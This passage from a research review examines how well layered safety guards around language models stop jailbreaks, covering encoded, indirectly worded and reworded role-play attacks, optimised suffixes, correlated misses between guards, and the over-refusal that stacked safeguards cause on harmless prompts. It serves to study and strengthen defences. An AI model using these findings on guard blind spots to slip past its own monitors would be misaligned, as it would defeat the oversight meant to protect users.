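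Guards that performed very differently on published attacks performed more similarly on new ones. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful prompts from published collections, but only about a third of the newly written ones. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful published prompts and a similar share of the new ones. The large drop Young reports for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 51.1% to 24.8%, includes results on harmless prompts, which it nearly always passed. These made up more than a third of the published set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts.

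Young suspects that some guards were trained on the published prompts, though the test can't prove it. The new prompts also came from the study itself, and Young chose their styles expecting them to work. These prompts show that the guards have blind spots, but not how often real attackers would hit them.

### The same changes given to fifteen models

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guards and two versions of Mistral 7B set up to act as guards. They gave every model the same altered versions of 100 plainly unsafe requests, including misspellings, disguised keywords, encoded text and indirect wording. They also altered 100 harmless requests in the same ways, except for the indirect wording, to see whether a model that caught the harmful requests had understood them.

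Eleven of the fifteen guard models missed 21–51% of the versions that used indirect wording, such as euphemism, compared with 0–28% of the plain versions. The other four, IBM's Granite Guardian models, missed 3–9% of the indirect versions. The researchers wrote the indirect versions by hand, without fitting them to any guard, so these misses reflect a weakness in the guards rather than an attack transferring from one guard to another.

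Encoded text was harder still. For 12 of the 15 models, at least one of the three encodings hid every harmful request. General-purpose language models can often decode such text, so the protected model may be able to read a request that its guard cannot. The problem persisted in *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guards and found that encoded requests weakened them more than any other class of attack it tried. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of harmful prompts across the benchmark, but its F1 score on answers to encoded requests was 29.89%. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct.

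Two guard models can both fail to interpret an encoded request and still give opposite verdicts. With one of the encodings, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every request and the 8B version flagged none, so neither distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A stack of the two would still have blocked every request in that encoding, because the 2B model rejects text it can't interpret. That might be a reasonable policy for encoded text, which ordinary users rarely send, but it would be a poor one for unusual spelling or unfamiliar dialects.

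A low miss rate on familiar attacks can be misleading for a similar reason. The Granite models caught at least 98% of harmful requests placed inside a published role-play jailbreak, but most of them also flagged nearly all of the harmless requests inside it. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the jailbreak while keeping its logic. With the most successful variant counted for each request, miss rates rose from 0–2% to 29–98% for the Granite models, and from 27% to 87% and 33% to 80% for the two versions of ShieldGemma. These guards had apparently learned to recognise the attack's wording more than the harm in the request. Two such guards could seem to cover each other's misses on a public benchmark, yet both miss a slightly different attack.

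In their most quoted result, an optimised suffix of one token deceived the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average, with a range from 8% to 97%, and a suffix of four tokens deceived each model at least 81% of the time. The researchers seem to have optimised the suffixes against each model separately. If so, the result shows that every one of these models is easy to attack directly, but not whether a suffix built for one would work on another.

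The test used only 100 requests, all of them blatant, and the researchers warn against treating good scores as evidence of general robustness. They also did not check whether the altered requests would get a harmful answer from a protected model.

### Guards with a common base model or training data

Guards with the same base model may fail together, and some evidence from general-purpose language models supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong are more likely to pick the same wrong answer if they share a developer or a base architecture. Accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so improving two guards could in principle make their remaining mistakes more alike.

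That measure doesn't apply directly to guards with only two verdicts, since two guards that both misjudge a request necessarily give the same wrong answer. The useful measure for guards is how often they misjudge the same requests. Bassani and Sanchez's results give a partial view of this, because several of their models, including Llama Guard and both versions of its descendant Aegis-Guard, share a base.

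| Base model | Guard | Misses, plain requests | Misses, indirect wording | Misses, public jailbreaks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard | 14% | 48% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B | Aegis-Guard Permissive | 6% | 34% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral with standard instructions | 13% | 38% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral with MD-Judge's instructions | 2% | 36% | 3% |
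| Mistral 7B | MD-Judge | 3% | 39% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ShieldGemma 2B | 26% | 51% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 49% | 29% |

The three models based on Mistral missed almost the same share of indirect requests, which is consistent with a shared weakness. But their miss rates on public jailbreaks ranged from 0% to 55%. The two versions of plain Mistral had identical weights and differed only in their moderation instructions, yet one missed 55% of the jailbreaks and the other missed 3%.

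Similar miss rates don't prove that guards miss the same requests, either. If one guard misses 38 of 100 requests and another misses 39, they could have 38 misses in common or none. Settling this would require each guard's verdict on each request, so that shared misses could be compared between pairs of guards with the same base model and pairs with different ones.

Guards from the same family can differ widely in how many harmful prompts they detect. In Young's test, Llama Guard 3 1B detected 57.6% and the 8B version 21.8%, though the smaller guard also misclassified over a third of the harmless prompts. IBM's two Granite Guardian models detected 77.1% and 49.9%. Some of these differences may come from thresholds or output formats, so guards in the same family may still share weaknesses.

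The evidence on training data is mixed. Bassani and Sanchez write that most available guards were trained on datasets derived from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. They think this data probably contained no encoded requests, which would explain why so many guards can't decode them. If that is right, two guards with different base models and developers could still miss the same attacks because neither was trained on examples of them.

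Guards trained on overlapping data do not always fail in the same way. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guards on long inputs and sorted them into five groups by how they failed. WildGuard and ShieldGemma broke down almost completely, GuardReasoner tended to miss harm in the middle of the text, and Llama Guard 4 became unreliable to different degrees on prompts and answers. PolyGuard, trained partly on translations of WildGuard's data, was one of the two guards that held up well. How well a guard handles long text may depend more on its base model or the length of its training examples than on which harms those examples describe.

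The results for image guards suggest the same conclusion. LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard come from the same research project and were probably trained on much the same safety data, yet Shi and colleagues' images transferred between any two guards at most 3.7% of the time. Shared training data may therefore matter more for whether guards have the same blind spots than for whether tiny changes fitted to one model's internals transfer to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed faced a similar uncertainty with safeguards that all protected the same model. They could neither show nor rule out that this shared model caused the failures that remained after accounting for difficulty.

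A developer choosing a second guard can't predict what it will add from its name or base model. Testing both guards on the same new requests would be more informative, especially on the kinds of request that the first guard misses.

### Joint attacks on guards

None of these studies optimised an attack against several guards at once and then tested it on another guard. Nie and colleagues' moderation test comes closest, but its source models were image encoders, and its attacks fooled general-purpose models asked to act as moderators. In a test of complete pipelines, an attack prepared on a stand-in succeeded 33% of the time against a different pipeline.

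The results on single guards suggest two possible outcomes for a joint attack. If each guard's weaknesses lie in a different part of the model, as Furniturewala and Zubiaga's experiment suggests, a joint attack might fool every source guard and still fail on a new one, as Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images did. If guards have learned the same misleading cues from similar data, a joint attack should find those cues and transfer well, as Wallace and colleagues' one-word triggers did between text classifiers. A fair test would need unoptimised requests with the same framing, so that a weakness shared by all the guards is not mistaken for a successful joint attack.

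Many services may run the same guard. Bassani and Sanchez found that Meta's Llama Guard models accounted for 87% of guard downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face up to February 2025, and Llama Guard 3 8B alone for 56%. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, and newer guards have appeared since. If two services run the same public guard with the same settings, an input that passes one will nearly always pass the other, so the attack doesn't have to transfer to a different model.

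## How often layered guards miss the same attack

How often an attack gets past every guard depends on how much the guards' misses overlap, which can't be determined from their separate miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards is the most detailed attempt to measure this overlap in language-model systems. Much of the apparent shared weakness in their data had other causes.

### The joint miss rate

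Suppose two guards read the same set of attacks, and one misses a share p₁ of them and the other a share p₂. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the guards' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, positive if the guards tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The formula is exact because it is the definition of correlation rearranged. People who argue for stacking guards usually use only the product p₁p₂ and leave out the correlation term.

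For two guards that each miss 10%, the product is 1% and the square root is 9%.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks both guards miss | Share of guard A's misses that guard B stops |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A correlation of only 0.2 between the guards' misses nearly triples the joint miss rate compared with independent misses. But even at 0.5, adding guard B cuts the share of attacks that get through from 10% to 5.5%.

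The correlation between two guards' misses can be misleading when one guard is much better than the other. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) therefore compares it with the highest value possible given their miss rates. If one guard misses 2% of attacks and the other misses 50%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.14. At that value, the weaker guard misses every attack the stronger one misses, so adding it blocks no more attacks.

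Guards can miss the same attacks without sharing a flaw. Suppose one attack in five is hard, and each guard misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each guard then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if their misses on the hard attacks are independent, both guards miss a quarter of those, or 5% of all attacks, so their misses have a correlation of 0.44. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in input difficulty can make independently written programs fail together.

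### Three kinds of overlap

The formula describes a fixed set of inputs, but an attacker can choose new ones after learning about the guards. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities that people often treat as one:

1. **Shared vulnerable requests:** the harmful requests that an attacker can get past each guard, using a separate attack for each.
2. **Joint misses:** the individual prompts that every guard misses.
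3. **Assembled attack success:** how often an attacker succeeds against the whole system at once.

The share of requests that are vulnerable at both guards can differ widely from the share with a joint miss, where a single prompt passes both. For example, one guard may be easily fooled by role play and the other by unusual spelling. Out of 100 harmful requests, an attacker might find 80 for which a role-play prompt passes the first guard and a misspelled prompt passes the second. Those 80 requests are vulnerable at both guards, but there are no joint misses if each guard blocks all the prompts built for the other. An attacker who then targets both guards together might find a single prompt that passes both for 30 of the requests. The 80% figure would therefore overstate how often one prompt can get past both guards, and the lack of joint misses in the first test would understate it.

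Only joint misses fit the formula. The developer ultimately cares about assembled attack success, which nobody can calculate from the other two.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, which has weak safety training, and later around Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily. Only one, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, was a guard model in the usual sense. Two were filters for improbable text or odd tokens, and two were probes on an early and a middle layer of the protected model. The sixth was a refusal-priming prompt, which encouraged the model to refuse. The seventh, a perturbation aggregator, made several altered copies of each prompt, sorted the model's answers into refusals and non-refusals, and returned one from the larger group.

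The researchers attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests, and repeated the experiment three times with different random seeds. Their main attack was a genetic search, which improves fluent prompts over many generations. A second attack used a language model that rewrote its own prompts. Both attacks adapted to the safeguard being tested. An attack counted as successful only if the safeguard let the prompt through and the protected model gave a harmful answer.

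| Safeguard around Vicuna | Success, genetic search | Success, attacker model | False refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Odd-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

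The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the genetic search. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the other five defenses made no measurable difference. Some of these five did well against easier attacks. The improbable-text filter blocked every prompt with a gibberish suffix, and the middle-layer probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in plain language, but neither blocked any of the comparison's 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search.

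A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, which introduced some error. When the researchers had it judge the same answer again, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, so the researchers gave those to a second model, which judged 167 of them harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

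### Why attacks agree with no guard present

The researchers first ran the genetic search three times against Vicuna with no safeguards to measure baseline agreement between runs. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. This agreement could not have come from a weakness shared by two guards.

The runs agreed because Vicuna answers some harmful requests readily and resists others, so each run tended to succeed on the easy requests and fail on the hard ones. The remaining disagreement came mostly from randomness in the search. Two sets of judgements on identical answers had a correlation of 0.926, so errors in judging explain only a small part of the disagreement.

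Two safeguards therefore need a correlation clearly above 0.620 before their overlap suggests a shared weakness. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The two probes, which read the same network at different depths, had the highest correlation, but it exceeded the benchmark by only 0.026, and the three estimates behind the benchmark differed by up to 0.094. Without the undefended runs for comparison, all 15 pairs would have looked like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

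An earlier version of the study used the same random sequence for different searches, so two ineffective safeguards could face identical attacks and produce identical results. The later version fixed this by giving every search its own sequence.

The researchers then estimated how much of the correlation came from the difficulty of the requests, which they measured by how often each request succeeded in the undefended runs. After they accounted for difficulty, the average correlation across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation in a statistical model that gave each request its own difficulty level.

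The safeguards are still not independent. The same number of attacks get through whether two guards share a flaw or the attacks are hard to stop. The cause matters for choosing a remedy. If most of the overlap comes from Vicuna's willingness to answer certain requests, replacing one weak safeguard with another of a different design won't help much, but training Vicuna to refuse those requests might.

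### The same prompts given to every safeguard

To measure how often safeguards missed the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model, and tested every prompt on every safeguard. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe each blocked none of the 800. Their results therefore had a correlation of 1, which reflects their failure to block anything rather than specific weaknesses they share.

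The odd-token filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. For most pairs of safeguards, the researchers could predict the correlation almost exactly from how closely each safeguard's results matched those of the bare model. The correlations therefore mainly measured whether the safeguards were active, not whether they used different methods.

The same data form a transfer matrix, which records how well the prompts built against each safeguard worked on every other. Excluding the guard model, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time on the safeguard they were built against and 69.5% of the time on the others. Prompts built against no safeguard succeeded 74–76% of the time on the two filters and two probes. Those four safeguards blocked so little that an attacker didn't need to adapt to them, so the similar success rates don't show that attacks tailored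 to one safeguard transfer to another.

The safeguard being tested accounted for 97.7% of the variation in success rates across the matrix, while the search that produced the prompts accounted for 0.7%. High success rates throughout a matrix can therefore mean either that attacks exploit common weaknesses or that most of the defences are inactive. Testing the same prompts on the undefended model distinguishes between these explanations.

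This control also exposes the opposite mistake, crediting a safeguard for blocking attacks that would have failed anyway. Around Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the bare model, because Llama 2 would have refused nearly everything the probe blocked. The odd-token filter blocked only 295 prompts but stopped many more attacks that would have worked than the probe did. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) is named for how widely a guard's own share of the refusals credited to it can vary.

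Comparing success rates from separate attacks can make a safeguard seem harmful. The genetic search succeeded 50% of the time against Llama 2 with the perturbation aggregator and 15% of the time without it. Most of this difference arose because the search against the aggregator happened to find better prompts. Those same prompts succeeded 53% of the time with the aggregator and 42% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

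### Attacking the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed next combined the safeguards into working systems and attacked each system directly. For comparison, they used the attacks on individual safeguards to predict how often attacks on each system would succeed, counting the requests that had succeeded against every safeguard in it.

| System around Vicuna | Measured success | Predicted from separate attacks | Success against best member alone |
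|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Odd-token filter and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The six-layer system let through 57.3% of attacks, ten percentage points more than predicted. This was better than its best member alone, which let through 64.7%, but the predicted improvement was more than twice as large. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. When the six layers guarded Llama 2, they let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 1.3% predicted from the separate attacks and 5.3% for their best member alone.

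The researchers attribute the gap between predicted and actual attack success to safeguards interacting once assembled, but randomness in the search could explain much of it. If two undefended runs each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.620, the formula for joint misses implies that both succeed on 67%. Predicting from separate runs would therefore underestimate attack success by seven points even with no safeguards. The gap for the two text filters was about the same size, although together they blocked at most 7 of the 800 shared prompts. Requiring success in six separate runs would widen the gap further.

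Whatever its cause, the error makes a system look safer than it is. A developer who tests each layer separately and counts only the requests that get past all of them may credit the guards with stopping attacks that failed by chance.

### A different attacker

The guard model cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%. The attacker model still succeeded against it 19.3% of the time, even though it tried a median of only 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Against every other safeguard, the attacker model did worse than the genetic search, as expected given its smaller budget.

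Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the reversal to differences in the prompts. The genetic search wrapped requests in elaborate framings that the guard classified as jailbreaks, while the attacker model reworded the requests themselves until they looked harmless. This fits Bassani and Sanchez's finding that many guards miss requests that are worded indirectly.

The guard helped less against this attack than it might appear from the 19.3% figure. The attacker model succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so most of the attempts that failed against the guard would probably have failed anyway. The refusal-priming prompt, which had been useless against the genetic search, cut the attacker model's success rate to 7%.

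This is an argument for layers. A developer who kept only the best safeguard against one attack would lose a safeguard that worked against a different attack. The improbable-text filter stopped suffix attacks completely. But this benefit arises when different layers stop different attackers. A single attacker who can choose a method will choose one that the whole system handles badly. The 2% success rate against all seven safeguards comes from the genetic search, the attack that the guard model handled best, so it may greatly overstate the system's strength.

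The attacker model's results confirmed the comparison with undefended runs. Its runs against undefended Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.296, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.030. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the correlation here and 34% with the genetic search on Llama 2, so the 71% figure is specific to one attack on one model.

### What layering costs in false refusals

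Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals with 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful requests. They counted a false refusal whenever a safeguard blocked the prompt or Vicuna refused it.

Of the 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused with at least one of the safeguards when each was tested alone. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81, so the safeguards tended to lead to refusals of the same prompts. This overlap is useful because it means fewer harmless requests are refused in total. Pairing guards that judge requests very differently may catch more attacks, but it may also cause more false refusals.

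The assembled system refused 83 prompts, which cancelled the benefit of the overlap. No safeguard on its own had caused the model to refuse 23 of them. Random search could explain the gap in attack success but not these extra refusals, because the prompts were fixed and the result was identical in all three repetitions. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator change the model's input, so the probes run on altered activations. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, the assembled system refused 398.

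The guard model alone let through 3% of genetic-search attacks and refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards more than tripled false refusals and reduced attack success by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance.

These prompts are deliberately awkward, so the rates would be far lower in ordinary use. With its threshold set to block 1% of general instructions, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the matched prompts. Layered guards can flag very little ordinary traffic, and Anthropic's production system flagged only 0.05% of live exchanges. Even when the average is low, people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous, such as biologists or security researchers, may be refused often.

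Developers sometimes estimate the combined false refusal rate by assuming that layers err independently. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, uses published false refusal rates for seven layers to calculate that together they would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries. It estimates about 2.6% for a version in which a flag from one layer raises a running risk score instead of causing an immediate refusal. Neither figure comes from running the system, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's experience suggests that interactions between layers could make the real rate higher.

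Requiring more than one flag to block a prompt reduces false refusals but lets through many more attacks. In the earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated that blocking on any one of seven flags would let through 1% of attacks and refuse 52% of harmless prompts. Requiring two flags would lower refusals to 30% but let through 19% of attacks, and requiring three would lower refusals to 11% but let through 43%. Their safeguards were too uneven for voting to work well, since the guard model was often the only one to catch an attack.

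### Limits of the study

Both protected models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, and they are much weaker than current commercial models. Each attack was a single message, so the results may not hold when an attacker spreads a request over several turns. The requests all came from one benchmark, and the comparison on shared prompts used only one of the three repetitions.

Only one safeguard was a strong guard model, so the study can't show how often two strong guards fail together. The method also works poorly on guards that rarely fail. If a guard misses 3 attacks in 100, its correlation with another guard can change a lot if one or two of those misses fall on different attacks. The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were only 0.014 to 0.110, mostly because it had so few misses, so they are weak evidence that it fails independently.

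Llama 2 posed a similar problem. The genetic search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests without safeguards, and the correlations between undefended runs were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The third run showed that the benchmark was too unstable to support any conclusion, although the data from the first two had seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. Measuring correlation between strong guards would take many more requests, or attacks that beat them more often.

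### Correlated errors in other panels of models

Yang's experiment is closer to a stack of several capable guards. It tested systems that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Four language models acted as judges, and a separate layer used 174 fixed rules to match patterns in the text. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 were harmful enough to block.

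Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both it and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang translates such results into a number of independent layers:

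equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) ÷ log(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the guards' separate miss rates. Two guards that each miss 10% are worth 2 layers if they jointly miss 1%, but only 1.26 if they jointly miss 5.5%. When Yang counted referrals to a human reviewer as misses, any two judges were worth 1.2–1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge were worth 1.9–2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other.

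A guard that works in a different way therefore seems more valuable than another language model with a similar score. Yang also found that a guard's score alone poorly predicts how much it adds to a system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but a system that also had three judges let through the same actions as before, because the judges already caught what the new rules caught.

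The rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set that its rules had not been written for. On another team's collection, every layer missed most actions, and the rule layer's misses overlapped much more with the judges'. No one had adapted the actions to evade the system, though an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that avoid triggering them.

The measured miss rate also depends on whether a study counts a referral to human review as a catch. One judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, and changing this rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A developer should count a referral as protection only if somebody will act on it in time.

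Larger panels lose even more of their apparent independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

where k is the number of judges. Here it gives 2.18, and with the same correlation no number of extra judges could raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If nine guards overlapped to that extent, about 5% of attacks would pass all of them.

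In Kohli's study, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, far less than the 71% in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main result. Much of the gap may come from different definitions of difficulty. Kohli used disagreement among human readers, while Alotaibi and Ahmed used the behaviour of the protected model. An item that confuses language models but not people counts as difficult under Alotaibi and Ahmed's definition but as a shared error under Kohli's. Yang's estimate ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers defined difficulty and how referrals were counted, and Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share.

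Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 verdicts from 28 models on four approve-or-reject tasks. The estimated correlation between the models' underlying scores, before a threshold turns each score into a verdict, averaged about 0.6 for open models from different families. At that correlation, two guards that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss about 3.9% of them, which is a correlation of 0.32 between the misses themselves. Running the same model again on the same item gave a median correlation of 1.00, so asking one guard several times is almost no substitute for adding another.

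A stack in which any guard can block works like a rule that accepts a case only if every model approves. Li and Hai prove that, in their mathematical model, such a rule lets through more bad cases as the models' judgments of those cases become more correlated. Accounting for correlation also changed the best number of approvals to require in about 41% of the cases they examined. But most of the improvement over simple majority voting came from weighting the two kinds of error by their severity, which a developer can do without measuring correlation.

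Models with different names and developers may not make errors independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Cunningham and colleagues tested guards built for production, scoring about 7,000 exchanges from human jailbreak attempts with a probe and two external classifiers of different sizes. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three guards were trained on similar data. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and used less compute. Like Yang's results, these findings support combining guards that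 use different inputs. But the testers had not designed their jailbreaks to fool the probe, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe stopped no attacks once the genetic search had adapted to it.

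## Training image classifiers to fail on different inputs

If guards tend to miss the same attacks, a developer could try to train them to miss different ones. Researchers have attempted this with image classifiers since at least 2017, usually with an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several classifiers into one answer. Papers on the subject make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an attack built against one member rarely fools the others. The second is that the ensemble withstands an attacker who targets all its members at once.

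An ensemble can be vulnerable even when attacks rarely transfer between its members. Suppose an attacker can fool one classifier only by altering the top left corner of a photograph, and another only by altering the bottom right. An attack that alters just one of these corners doesn't transfer, but an attacker who alters both corners fools both classifiers. The usual limit on image attacks allows this because it applies to each pixel separately, so altering one corner doesn't reduce how much the attacker can alter the other.

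Most of these ensembles average their members' outputs, so an attacker can succeed without fooling every member. Layered guards that block an input if any one guard flags it should be somewhat harder to beat than an averaging ensemble with the same members.

### Learning from other models' attacks

Adversarial training means altering training images to fool a classifier, then training it to label them correctly. A version that needs less compute alters each image in a single step along the gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a flaw in this version. An ImageNet classifier trained this way misclassified 26.6% of images altered by a one-step white-box attack, but 36.3% of images built against a different, undefended classifier. This is a warning sign, because a white-box attacker has full access to the classifier and could have used the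 same transferred images, so should never do worse.

When the white-box attacker first took a small random step, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Training had produced misleading gradients close to the training images, which weakened the one-step attack but left the classifier vulnerable. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it explains several of the inflated results in this field.

Ensemble adversarial training, introduced by Tramèr and colleagues, takes some of the training attacks from other models, so the classifier in training can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradients. They start with a few ordinary classifiers that are already trained and stay fixed. In each batch of training images, they replace half with adversarial versions, built against either the classifier in training or one of the fixed ones. The method produces a single classifier and uses the fixed ones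 only to generate attacks.

They tested the result with 20 attacks transferred from held-out models and recorded the most damaging. These are the error rates for one architecture, Inception ResNet v2:

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial, own attacks only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
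| Adversarial, with other models' attacks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Transferred attacks became much less effective, and the error rate on unaltered images rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Stronger white-box attacks still worked about as well as on the earlier adversarially trained classifier. The method therefore protects against an attacker who lacks the weights, and even then its theoretical guarantee covers only attacks not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. An attack crafted jointly on three held-out models did no better than attacks crafted on each alone, although later work by Liu and colleagues had some success against adversarially trained classifiers using much larger groups of source models.

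In a 2017 competition, the accuracy of defenses varied widely with the attack used. The classifier from Tramèr and colleagues came first of 70 entries in the opening round, and many later entries built on it. The final winner labelled 95.3% of adversarial images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry, which randomly altered each image before passing it to the Tramèr classifier, never fell below 53.6%. Since attackers can choose their method, the worst result is more useful to a defender than the average.

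### Spreading out the wrong answers

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains the members of an ensemble together so that they divide probability differently among the wrong labels. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted every member to give the correct label the highest probability, so that the ensemble would stay accurate. For example, if three members each give "dog" a probability of 70% for a picture of a dog, one might divide the other 30% among car, frog and ship, another among plane, truck and cat, and another among bird, deer and horse. An alteration that pushes one member towards "cat" should then do little to push the others towards it.

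The training minimises

sum of the members' ordinary losses − α × H − β × log D.

H is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. To calculate D, the researchers remove the correct label's probability from each member's prediction and scale the remaining probabilities to form a vector of length 1. D is the squared volume these vectors span, which is 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when any two are identical. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. Without the entropy term, each member would do best by giving the correct label a probability of 100%, which would leave no probability on the wrong labels to diversify.

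A guard with only two verdicts has one wrong label for any input, so every member's list contains a single number. After scaling, all the lists are identical and D is always 0. ADP therefore can't be applied directly to such guards, though it might suit a guard that sorts requests into many categories.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three small networks trained with ADP seemed much more robust than an ordinary ensemble. Under PGD, a standard attack that takes many small gradient steps, it labelled 48.4% of altered images correctly, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary ensemble, with ε set to 0.01 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. ADP added about 10% to training time and reduced error on unaltered images from 6.78% to 6.56%.

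That attack took only ten steps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained their own ADP ensembles and attacked them with 50 steps from five random starting points. Accuracy was 9.3% at ε = 0.01 and 0.4% at ε = 0.02, where Pang and colleagues had reported 30.4%. *TRS* reports similar accuracies of 9.0% and 0.1% from another 50-step test, so most of ADP's apparent robustness was due to the weak attack used to test it.

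ADP also showed signs of gradient masking. With eight members and ε = 0.02, an ADP ensemble classified 4.9% of images correctly under a white-box attack but only 0.4% under attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attacks ADP and other defences, and Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that such ensembles remain highly vulnerable. The paper also concludes that several small improvements to an attack, each lowering accuracy by a few percentage points, can together bring a weak defence's accuracy close to zero.

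### Separating the gradients

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) introduced GAL, which works on the members' gradients instead of their outputs. GAL adds a training penalty that rises with the cosine similarity between two members' gradients. Lowering that similarity should reduce transfer, according to Demontis and colleagues' formula.

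The method works unevenly. In the three-member GAL ensemble that Yang and colleagues trained, more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the members. The ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images was 88.3%, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary ensemble. *TRS* attributes GAL's weakness to a lack of smoothness, which can let the members' boundaries lie close together even where their gradients differ. The paper also objects to using the plain cosine, because its lowest value, −1, occurs when the gradients point in opposite directions. Fully minimizing it would make two members contradict each other rather than merely differ.

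### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

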